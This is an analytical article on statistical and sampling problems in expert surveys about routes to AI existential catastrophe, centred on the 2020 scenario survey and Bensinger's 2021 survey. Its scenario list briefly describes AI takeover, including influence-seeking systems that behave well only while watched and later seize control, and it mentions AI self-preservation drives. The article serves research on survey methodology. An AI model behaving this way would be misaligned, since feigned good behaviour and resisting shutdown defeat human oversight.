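# Measurement problems in surveys of experts on AI catastrophe scenarios

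## What scenario surveys ask, and the one that found no front-runner

Surveys of experts on AI catastrophe scenarios collect opinions about how artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A scenario, which some researchers call a "threat model", describes one way this could happen. In one scenario, a single machine seizes control of the world. In another, two nuclear powers go to war because one of them is about to gain a decisive lead in military AI.

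There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so comparing the routes to one depends on judgement, and the obvious people to ask are those who work on the problem. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) reported the best-known such survey in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they asked researchers in AI safety and AI governance to divide probability among five named scenarios and an "other" option. Seventy-five people replied, and no named scenario came out ahead.

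### Two different questions

Organisers can ask an expert how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI is. They can also ask the expert to suppose that one has happened and to say which route led to it. The second question calls for a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true:

P(scenario | catastrophe) = P(scenario and catastrophe) / P(catastrophe)

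Suppose one researcher puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 60%, and both think a quarter of that chance comes from war. Both would answer 25% to the conditional question, but the first sees a 0.25% chance of an AI-driven war that ends humanity's prospects, and the second sees a 15% chance. Two people can also agree on 10% overall while one has only war in mind and the other only a rogue AI.

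The 2020 scenario survey included both questions. The median answer to the overall question was 10% and the mean 23%, according to one of the organisers, who commented on a similar survey, Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021). For the next 50 years alone, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. Drawing on the unpublished full paper, the blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) that individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The main advantage of the conditional question is that it sets this disagreement aside, but a respondent who answered 0.1% has to imagine a world they think will almost certainly never exist, and then divide the probability among scenarios.

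Asking about separate routes to catastrophe is useful mostly because an overall risk figure doesn't help people choose what to work on. Someone who expects a hostile AI system to take over will want research into how training shapes a system's goals, while someone who expects a war will want diplomacy and arms control and may consider the training research irrelevant. *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development* (2021), an essay on why AI matters for the very long-run future, distinguishes general arguments, which leave out the details of how AI threatens that future, from more specific ones, which at their most detailed set out a complete threat model. The choice between them affects how people rank AI-related interventions.

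Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wanted to know which AI catastrophe scenarios leading researchers found plausible. Critics had attacked the original scenarios, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and other writers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that were less thorough than a book and had not been peer reviewed. Working out any one scenario properly takes a long time, so the organisers wanted to help people decide which to work on. They also wanted to record the full spread of views, because the opinions of senior people shape what everyone else in a small field believes.

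### What respondents saw

The organisers invited 135 people and received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. The invitees included staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and at least eight other organisations, as well as some independent researchers. Bensinger notes that the organisers tried to restrict the survey to people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Before the launch they held about ten "walkthroughs", calls in which a tester filled in the questionnaire while thinking aloud. One of the three organisers describes these calls in *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which covers what went well and what went badly.

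The questionnaire defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes catastrophes that AI causes directly and those that would not have happened without its contribution. It also includes a future in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of what they could have had.

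The definition includes some catastrophes that AI doesn't cause. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader pointed out that it covers a nuclear war in 2050 unrelated to AI, if a well-behaved advanced AI would have prevented the war had it been built in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear. One respondent remembered not knowing whether to count them. An organiser guessed that most participants never thought of the problem and that it did little harm to the results, but acknowledged that this was hard to tell.

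Respondents then read short descriptions of five scenarios, which the organisers had picked because they were the most prominent in earlier discussion:

- "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's 2014 book. A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", after a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems behave well for as long as good behaviour keeps them in use. Later, when they are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
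- Part 1 of "What failure looks like", from the same essay. AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. Alexander illustrates this with a robot policeman whose makers tell it to lower the crime rate and who does so by making crimes hard to report.
- War. Humans fight a war that developments in AI made possible or made worse, and the war causes the catastrophe. People take the fatal decisions, perhaps with nuclear weapons, perhaps with AI-enabled ones.
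- Misuse. One or more actors deliberately use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of the kind just described. A terrorist group with an AI-designed pathogen would fit, and so would a dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to make itself permanent.

The first three are takeover scenarios, in which AI systems with goals people do not want end up making the most important decisions. The descriptions exclude some cases to keep the scenarios distinct, but several respondents complained that they still overlapped. A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else.

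An unusual rule also barred respondents from estimating any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The rule screens out snap judgements, but it also means that the figure for each scenario can come from a different group of people. Each group may be biased, because people who have spent a long time thinking about a scenario are likely to be those who take it seriously. *Lessons learned* raises the same concern in its general advice against setting the bar for expertise too high.

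### What they answered

The five named scenarios had medians between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios". An even split across the six options would give each about 17%.

The lowest and highest medians for the named scenarios are very close. On the overall-risk question, respondents picked from a list of values that had nothing between 10% and 15%. If the scenario questions used the same list, nobody could have answered 12.5%, and a median of 12.5% means only that the two middle answers were 10% and 15%. The five medians would then all lie within half a step of one another on that list.

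Individual answers were much less alike. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more. But 96% of people gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two, and 64% to at least three. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of answers, was between 15 and 31 percentage points depending on the option. For "Superintelligence", the middle half ran from 5% to 20%.

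Clarke and colleagues also report the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the answers from their mean. It was between 9 and 18 points. For comparison, they describe a case in which respondents split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of the answers would be 100% and the rest 0%, so the mean would be 16.7% and the average distance from it about 28 points. Complete agreement would give zero. The actual respondents were therefore between a third and two thirds of the way from consensus to total polarisation. The finding of no front-runner describes the group's averages and doesn't mean that each of the 75 respondents thought the scenarios about equally likely.

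Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median certainty of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one can be of the odds on a fair die). Correlations between scenarios were weak, so a person's high answer on one scenario did little to predict their answer on another. Clarke added that the one-hour rule might have hidden stronger correlations.

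When the organisers added up each respondent's probabilities for the three scenarios in which AI systems take control, the median total was 50%. The separate medians for those scenarios sum to at most 37.5%, because medians, unlike means, do not necessarily add up. Whether the survey found a front-runner therefore depends on whether takeover is counted as one scenario or three.

Some 69% of respondents also said that they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. The organisers caution that these respondents may simply have come to think that something else would happen first, rather than finding Bostrom's story less convincing. Conditional probabilities over a complete set of separate scenarios have to sum to 100%, and almost all of the rivals to "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the four years before publication. A researcher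 who starts to take a new scenario seriously therefore has to take probability away from an old one, even if the old one seems as dangerous as before.

All of this comes from an abbreviated version of the results. The three authors posted it with the questionnaire and a document on the survey's limitations, and offered the full version to readers who wrote to them with a reason. They had promised participants that nobody else would see the raw answers. That promise was reasonable in such a close-knit field, but it means outsiders can't recompute the results.

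### How people read the result

Researchers disagreed considerably, most were unsure, and the catch-all had the highest median. Several respondents described scenarios in their comments, most of which had no public write-up. The authors inferred that people should work out the neglected scenarios in more detail and look for new ones, especially as "Superintelligence" had received far more scrutiny than the rest but was not rated more likely. They conceded that the disagreement might instead mean that progress on such work is hard. They also wrote that they would do many things differently a second time and that readers should treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

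*Lessons learned* says more bluntly that the team had not preregistered its analysis, meaning that it had not committed in advance to particular hypotheses and tests. The team looked at the data, wrote up conclusions, and started again after reviewers said these were flawed. This matters more for the choice of which pattern to call the key result than for the medians, which simply describe the responses.

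Alexander was surprised that no scenario came out ahead. He had expected war and misuse to rank above the more speculative scenarios, if only because people could destroy themselves with AI's help before anything stranger happened. He concluded that the field has no unified picture of what will go wrong. He also noticed a slight tendency for people to worry most about their own line of work, with policy people more concerned about war and misuse and technical people about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. He estimated the difference at about 10% against 15% from graphs he found hard to read, so this is weak evidence at best. He was wrong to write that researchers mostly gave about a 10% chance to unaligned AI causing human extinction. The 10% was for any existential catastrophe due to AI, which includes wars, misuse and futures in which humanity survives.

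In the Alignment Newsletter issue *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* (2021), Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, stressed that the scenarios came out roughly equal even though individual respondents were opinionated and had not just spread their probability evenly. He took this as a further reason not to rely on Bensinger's survey of overall risk, which he summarised in the same issue. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. People who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen could all still be right about the overall risk. But when they disagree this much, many of them must be using a mistaken model of the danger, and they base their estimates of overall risk on the same models.

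Other readers used the survey's estimates. Within a day of publication, the keeper of a public database of existential-risk estimates had added the six medians to it. In 2023 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxime Riche, matched each scenario to a field of work and calculated that research on cooperation would be only about half as important as research on the hardest version of AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Clarke replied that the survey could not support this because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and each field affects more than one scenario, since better cooperation, for example, could make both war and misaligned AI less likely. Riche answered that uncertain figures are still worth using when nobody has better ones, and that the overlaps did not look large to him, especially between the three takeover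 scenarios and the other two. He granted that a more precise model would help in matching fields to scenarios, and his ranking of the fields depends on that matching.

### Opinions of 2020

The respondents answered more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, when Christiano's essay was less than two years old. They may well answer differently today, and later surveys have done little to update the scenario figures. In 2021 Bensinger asked about two causes of catastrophe, too little technical safety research and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The 44 respondents gave median probabilities of 20% and 30%, respectively. Another researcher, commenting on the LessWrong copy, described a planned survey that would ask about components of scenarios, such as the speed of AI progress, and combine them into many possible futures.

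The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Clarke noted in 2022 that the 2016 and 2022 editions covered the overall chance of very bad outcomes but did not go into scenarios in detail. The 2023 edition had respondents rate how much concern each of several AI-related scenarios deserved, but these ratings do not show how respondents would divide the probability among the scenarios. A fourth edition followed in December 2024. Globaia reports that it surveyed 1,580 researchers and cites a 10% figure from it with no date attached. AI Impacts' wiki lists ESPAI's extinction estimate as evidence that does not point to any specific scenario. The 2020 survey therefore remains the usual reference for how experts divide the risk between routes, more for lack of an alternative than for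 its quality.

Interpreting a result like this requires knowing who answered, what the options were, how the question was asked, and how the answers were combined. Here, 75 of 135 people answered, all from a field whose members had mostly joined it because they were already worried. The survey listed three kinds of AI takeover as separate options but grouped every scenario that nobody had yet written up into one. It asked for conditional probabilities, under a broad definition of catastrophe that at least one respondent was unsure how to apply. The organisers then took a separate median for each option, and similar medians can come from respondents who are all undecided or from respondents who flatly contradict one another.

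## Deciding who counts as an expert

The list of people a survey's organisers invite is called the sampling frame. Many professions already have a list that organisers can start from, such as the medical register for doctors. No such register exists for people who study AI catastrophes, so organisers have to compile their own list. Because the field is small, including or leaving out a few institutions can change the result.

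In his May 2021 survey, Bensinger asked about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. This question excluded war and deliberate misuse, which the 2020 scenario survey included in its overall question. The narrower risk can't be more probable than the broader one, yet its median estimate was 30%, compared with 10% for the broader risk in 2020. The surveys were only nine months apart, and four institutions were on both lists.

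### Where the names come from

Both surveys relied mainly on the staff of named organisations. Staff are easy to list, and nearly all will have thought about the subject. They probably agree with one another more than strangers would, since people apply to places whose research they find convincing, and employers prefer applicants who do. Someone who studied the arguments for AI catastrophe and rejected them has little reason to take such a job, so sampling staff mostly excludes informed sceptics.

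Authors who publish at chosen venues are a much broader group. For the 2023 edition of ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, found email addresses for 92% of them, and received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses. This method includes people who think the whole subject is nonsense and many who have hardly considered it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It excludes most governance researchers, who rarely publish at machine-learning conferences, and people who write about AI risk mainly in books and blog posts, where most of the 2020 scenarios came from. The exact choice of venues seems to matter less. The 2022 edition covered two conferences, and when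 Grace and colleagues added four more venues, authors from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample.

Organisers can also survey the attendees of an event. In the comments on *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a reader explained why the post ignored surveys taken at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). Participants would be "extremely self-selected", because they had chosen to work on AGI or to attend the conference. A high response rate doesn't correct this, since the people with other views did not attend.

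Asking colleagues for nominations can reach people who don't work for any institution. The 2020 organisers invited independent researchers whom the surveyed groups had recommended, and one researcher at OpenAI gave Bensinger most of his names of people who had recently left the company. But people nominate those they know and respect, so critics who never joined the field, or who fell out with it, are unlikely to be named.

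Different kinds of experts give different answers. Astral Codex Ten recalls a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative areas put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked about human extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. The last group had only 15 people, and the uncertainty range for their median ran from 1.9% to 14%, so the gap between them and the AI experts could easily be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between them and the superforecasters.

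### People who join because they are already convinced

Suppose that out of 1,000 well-informed people, 200 consider an AI takeover the most plausible route to catastrophe and 800 favour some other route. One in ten of the 200 goes to work on AI risk, and one in a hundred of the 800 does. The field then has 20 researchers who favour takeover and 8 who don't. Takeover has the support of 71% of researchers but only 20% of the people who could have become researchers. In terms of odds:

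odds in the field = odds in the wider pool × (entry rate of believers / entry rate of others)

Here the odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, or 20 to 8, so 71% of the researchers (20 out of 28) hold the view. The result would still be 71% if the organisers invited every researcher and all of them answered. That figure is correct for what researchers think, but as an estimate of what well-informed people think it has selection bias, which is error that arises because the people invited differ in their views from the population of interest.

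These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes the same argument about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and within AI they are more likely to work on AGI. In a collection of past predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI Impacts acknowledges that AGI researchers may simply have known more, so it treats the gap between the groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. This evidence concerns dates, and the bias in opinions about routes to catastrophe could be larger or smaller.

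Selection also affects the group that people leave. A general forecaster who comes to believe that AI will probably end in disaster has a good reason to switch to AI safety research, and the forecasters who remain are then more sceptical on average. The effect is smaller when the remaining group is large. In the example above, the share of the pool who expect a takeover falls from 20% to 18.5%.

Most of the 2020 respondents had lowered their probability for Bostrom's "Superintelligence" scenario since joining the field. This is the closest thing to evidence that a particular route to catastrophe drew many of them in, but the arrival of rival scenarios could explain the drop equally well.

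### Why Bensinger's figures were higher

| | 2020 scenario survey | Bensinger's survey, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 135 | about 117 |
| Replied | 75 (56%) | 44 (38%) |
| On both lists | MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy | the same four |
| On one list only | eight other organisations, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Montreal institute Mila; independent researchers | OpenAI, people who had recently left OpenAI, DeepMind |
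| Intended respondents | people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI | people who research long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work |
| Risk asked about | any existential catastrophe due to AI | a drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended |
| Median and mean | 10% and 23% | 30% and 40% |

For his survey on AI risk, Bensinger contacted MIRI's research team and the former OpenAI staff himself but relied on a representative at each of the other organisations to pass the survey on, so nobody knows exactly who was invited to respond. The OpenAI representative posted it in a chat channel with 85 members, asked only those who fitted the description of the intended respondents to reply, and guessed how many did. The Future of Humanity Institute's representative thought five to eight of the recipients there might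 not really qualify. No respondent named DeepMind as an employer.

One of the 2020 organisers thought several causes had combined. Some 2020 respondents may have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the definition, and a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely. Chance may also have played a part. Bensinger had already suggested other causes. He worked at MIRI, was known to consider the risk high, and had just been arguing about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, so some respondents may have anchored on that discussion or leaned towards the answer they thought he expected. The organiser added that MIRI staff made up a far larger share of Bensinger's sample than of the 2020 sample.

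Bensinger focused more on the overall makeup of the two lists. He thought the 2020 list had fewer AI researchers, more small groups and more organisations whose main concern was not advanced AI. He guessed that it might include people who worked mainly on something like biosecurity but had once spent a day carefully estimating the risk from AI, whereas his own list would include alignment researchers who had never tried to put a number on it. His questionnaire was also much shorter and might have attracted busier or less interested people. He also noted that the 2020 answer scale offered many more low probabilities than high ones. Even so, he said the 2020 organisers' way of choosing people was perhaps more natural than his own.

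Bensinger invited OpenAI staff and the 2020 organisers did not, which makes the gap between the two surveys' results harder to explain. His OpenAI respondents pulled his mean down, averaging only about 21% on the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended.

### How far five people can move a mean

The effect of MIRI's share is easy to calculate. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, 5 were at MIRI, and their mean answer was 0.8. The other 22 averaged 0.278. In the 2020 scenario survey, 1 of the 43 people who gave an affiliation was at MIRI. If *s* is MIRI's share of a sample, then

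mean = *s* × 0.8 + (1 − *s*) × 0.278

If MIRI's share of respondents, *s*, falls from 5/27 to 1/43, the mean falls from 0.37 to 0.29, even if nobody changes their mind and the wording stays the same. The two surveys' overall means differed by 17 percentage points, so MIRI's share could account for about half of the gap.

Respondents from MIRI and those who gave no affiliation account for much less of the gap between the medians. Without them, the median in Bensinger's survey was still 26%, compared with 10% in 2020. Bensinger was surprised that it stayed so high. The other explanations must account for most of that difference, but the available data can't separate them.

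The calculation also depends on respondents disclosing their affiliations. Seventeen of Bensinger's respondents gave none, and their answers averaged about 0.45, which raises the overall mean to 0.40. If they were a mixture of the same two groups, about a third of them would be MIRI staff, but they could just as well be pessimists from elsewhere. In the 2020 survey, 32 of the 75 respondents gave no affiliation.

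MIRI staff made up a large share of Bensinger's sample mostly because he invited many of them. They were 17 of the roughly 117 people he invited, or 15%, and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were only slightly more likely to reply than everyone else. Whether 19% or 2% is closer to the correct share for MIRI depends on which population the survey is supposed to represent.

### The mix of governance and technical researchers

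The 2020 survey's main result was how respondents divided probability among scenarios, and the mix of professions may affect that more than the share of respondents from any one employer. Governance and technical researchers each leaned slightly towards the scenarios closest to their own work, by roughly 15% against 10% according to Astral Codex Ten.

Suppose technical researchers average 15% for a takeover scenario and 10% for war, and governance researchers the reverse. In a sample with equal numbers of each, both scenarios average 12.5%. If four fifths of the sample are technical researchers, the takeover scenario averages 14% and war 11%. If four fifths work on governance, war leads by the same margin. The medians for the five named scenarios in 2020 differed by at most 2.5 points, so the balance of professions could create or hide a lead of that size. Differences this small between the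 professions could not hide a scenario that most people in both groups rated at 40%.

Bensinger's data contain another small sign of the divide. He had been quoting his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would put more than a 10% probability on a catastrophe caused by unsolved technical safety problems. In his survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58%) did so. Ten of the 15 technical safety researchers (67%) gave more than 10%, but only one of the four strategy researchers did. Four people are too few to support a conclusion about strategy researchers, but counting them as "AI safety researchers" lowers the share from 67% to 58%.

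### Knowledge of AI safety as a qualification

Some organisers might prefer to select people by what they know rather than by employer or job title. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how knowledge of AI safety correlates with opinions about it. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The survey was emailed to 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Most of those invited were authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The rest were about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

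Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of belief. In the first, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

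These are clusters of statements, and they don't show that AI experts fall into two camps. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, answers to one statement account for only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. Many respondents agreed with statements from both clusters: 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both.

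Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Even counting them, most of these AI experts didn't know one of the basic ideas behind takeover scenarios. Those who knew such terms were more worried. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the rest.

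Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. There is a good case for this, since people can be skilled at training neural networks without having thought about what a very capable system would do if someone tried to shut it down, just as people can write software without being security experts. A respondent who has never encountered the argument about shutdown can only give a first reaction to a question about takeover scenarios. Grace and colleagues report a similar pattern in ESPAI, where participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

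But people learn a literature's vocabulary largely because they find the literature worth reading. People who know the terms of homeopathy are more likely than others to believe in it, and nobody would restrict a survey on whether it works to them. If familiarity produced concern, giving people something to read should have some effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish an effect, and by similar amounts whichever passage people read. This is weak evidence, because only 87 people got past this stage, or around 20 per passage, and a few minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a field.

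Knowing the term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. Some 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, although most of them did not know the name for the argument. Requiring knowledge of machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields would instead produce a less worried sample, because the safety researchers were somewhat less familiar with those concepts than the others were.

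The comparison with safety researchers is weak in any case. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the group's published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that it had only seven members, most of whom came from one fellowship.

Testing people's vocabulary to decide who counts as an expert would especially bias a survey about scenarios. Instrumental convergence, for example, is a premise of the takeover scenarios but has nothing to do with a war between nuclear powers, so a test that required knowing the term would favour people who have studied takeover. A fairer test would ask people to explain the case for each scenario in terms its supporters would accept, and would admit anyone who could, whatever their own conclusions.

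### Inviting and reporting by cluster

An organiser can't avoid these choices but can make them openly and let readers see how much each one matters.

1. Define the population before collecting any names. "People employed to work on AI safety or governance" is one possible population. "People who understand the arguments, whatever they made of them" is another, and it includes academics who have read the case for AI catastrophe and were not persuaded.
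2. List the clusters in that population, meaning groups whose members probably share opinions, and estimate how many people are in each. Employer and type of work are the obvious divisions. The year people entered the field and the scenario that first drew them in would also be worth recording, because selection works through them.
3. Invite by cluster. In a small cluster this means everyone, and in a large one a random sample. Organisers should write to people directly where they can, since passing a survey through representatives left Bensinger unsure how many people had received it. They also need the number invited from each cluster to work out what non-respondents could change.
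4. Report the number invited, the number of replies and the answers for each cluster. An overall mean should weight each cluster by its share of the population, whatever its share of the replies:

overall mean = sum over clusters of (cluster's share of the population × cluster's mean)

People will disagree about how much of the field each group should count for, so organisers can publish the result under several weightings and let readers choose. With Bensinger's figures, the result is 0.29 if MIRI counts for 2% of the field and 0.37 if it counts for 19%.

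Reporting averages by cluster can reveal individual answers when clusters are small. The 2020 organisers had promised to keep those answers private, but only one respondent declared an affiliation with MIRI, so a MIRI average would have been that person's answer. Organisers can merge small clusters until each has at least about five replies. They should decide how to merge them before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose the grouping that makes the clusters look most alike or most different.

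## Estimating what non-respondents could change

In the 2020 scenario survey, 60 of the 135 people invited did not reply. Non-response on this scale can cause random error, which comes from chance in who replies, and non-response bias, which arises when the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. As Astral Codex Ten pointed out about earlier surveys of AI researchers, someone who thinks the whole issue is stupid may never return the form. Survey reports usually give a margin of error for random error and a sentence of caution about non-response bias, although the bias can be much larger.

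### Margins of error in a small field

If a share *p* of *n* respondents agree with a statement, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 75 replies and a share of 50%, this gives 11.3 percentage points. The formula assumes that the population is practically unlimited. When it has only *N* members and most of them have answered, there is less left to be wrong about, so statisticians multiply the margin by the finite-population correction:

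√((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)) = √(60 / 134) ≈ 0.67

This brings the margin down to 7.6 points. If all 135 people had answered, it would be zero.

The smaller figure is the right one for estimating what the 135 invitees think. The larger one would apply if the invitees were a random sample from a much bigger pool of researchers, which they were not. Both formulas also assume that the 75 respondents were chosen at random from the invitees, but each invitee decided whether to reply, and that decision may have been related to their opinions.

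The 2023 edition of ESPAI received 2,778 replies, enough for a margin of error under 2 percentage points, but 85% of the people it reached did not answer. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink the margin further but leave any non-response bias the same size.

### The worst case

In 1989 the economist Charles Manski proposed starting with no assumptions at all about why answers are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes this as the most credible place to begin. If *r* is the response rate, then

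mean of everyone invited = *r* × mean of respondents + (1 − *r*) × mean of non-respondents

The survey supplies everything on the right except the last mean. A probability can't be lower than 0% or higher than 100%, though, so the overall mean has to lie between these limits:

- lowest = *r* × mean of respondents
- highest = *r* × mean of respondents + (1 − *r*) × 100%

The distance between them is always the share of people who didn't answer, which in 2020 was 44 points.

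The survey found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. If all 75 respondents answered that question, 52 had lowered their probability. If none of the 60 non-respondents had lowered theirs, the share among all invitees would be 52 out of 135, or about 38%. If all of them had, it would be 112 out of 135, or 83%. Random error alone would give a range of only 62% to 76%.

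The mean for "Superintelligence" was 16% among respondents, but it could be anywhere from about 9% to 53% among all invitees. The scenarios can't all be at the top of their ranges, because each person has only 100% to divide. But if all 60 non-respondents were certain of "Superintelligence", it would average 53% among the invitees, and no other option would average more than about 14%. Without some assumption about the missing people, the survey results can't rule out that the invitees as a group considered one scenario much more likely than the others.

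*Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, recounts that Manski later extended the method to medians and other quantiles. The median of 135 answers is the 68th in order. If all 60 non-respondents would have said 0%, the median would be the 8th-lowest answer among the respondents, and if they would all have said 100%, it would be the 8th-highest. The middle half of answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, so the range for the median is at least that wide. If fewer than half of invitees reply, as in both Bensinger's survey and ESPAI, the non-respondents could put the median anywhere between 0% and 100%.

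### How different non-respondents would have to be

Nobody thinks that all 60 were certain of the same scenario. A milder test is to choose a result that would change the conclusion and work out what the non-respondents would have to believe to produce it:

required mean of non-respondents = (target − *r* × mean of respondents) / (1 − *r*)

For a scenario that averaged 16% among the 75 respondents, the results are:

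| Mean among all 135 invitees | Mean the 60 non-respondents would need |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 70% |

For the average estimate for "Superintelligence" across all invitees to reach 30%, non-respondents would have to average about 47%, whereas three quarters of the respondents who rated it gave it 20% or less. It is hard to see why non-respondents would differ so much from respondents at the same organisations. The finding that most people lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" is also fairly safe. It would be false of invitees as a whole only if no more than 15 of the 60 non-respondents had lowered theirs, compared with 52 of the 75 respondents.

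Smaller changes in the results would require a much smaller difference between respondents and non-respondents. Technical and governance researchers differed by about 5 points on the scenarios closest to their own work. If non-respondents differed from respondents by that much, the overall mean would move by 2.2 points, and the means of the five named scenarios span only about 3 points. Non-response could easily have changed their order, so there is no good reason to draw conclusions from which one came first.

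*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) describes a similar approach for election polls, in which the pollster states a limit on how far non-respondents might differ from respondents and reports the resulting range. With a limit of 20 points in either direction, the 16% becomes a range of 9% to 25%. The lower end is the same as in the worst case because the non-respondents' mean can't fall below zero. The limit is hard to defend because the survey itself contains no evidence for it.

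The same work calls weighting "useless" when the pollster knows nothing about the people who didn't answer. This limits what weighting answers by cluster, as advised, can fix. It corrects for one employer's staff replying more often than another's, but not for differences between respondents and non-respondents at the same employer.

### Skipped questions in the 2020 survey

People who return a questionnaire can still leave parts of it blank, which is called item non-response. The 2020 survey's one-hour rule required some of these blanks. The averages for different scenarios can come from different respondents, so they need not add up to 100%.

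Suppose 100 respondents assign probabilities to three options. Fifty of them give takeover 50%, war 30% and "other" 20%. The other fifty have never thought much about war, so they skip it and give takeover 60% and "other" 40%. Each person's answers add up to 100%, but the means of the answers given are 55% for takeover, 30% for war and 30% for "other", which add up to 115%. If those who skipped war would have given it 0%, its mean across all 100 respondents would be 15%, half the reported figure.

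Something like this seems to have happened in 2020. Clarke and colleagues reported means of 15% to 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other scenarios". A second published account, taken from a preprint of the full paper, gives 16%, 16% and 18% for the three takeover scenarios, 49% for the three together, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for other scenarios. But if war and misuse each averaged at least 15%, their means would add up to at least 30%, or 29% if both were rounded up, rather than 26%.

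The most likely explanation is that somebody subtracted 49% and 25% from 100% to get 26%. That works only if the means add up to 100%. With war and misuse at 15% or more each, the six means total at least 105%, and rounding can't explain the whole excess. The excess is what one would expect if different people answered for different scenarios, although some respondents may also have given answers that didn't add up to 100%, or the preprint may have used slightly different data.

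The 49% is weaker evidence. It comes from adding up each person's three answers and then averaging the totals, whereas the three separate means add up to 50%. The two methods must agree when the same people answer all three questions, so the one-point difference comes from either rounding or skipped answers.

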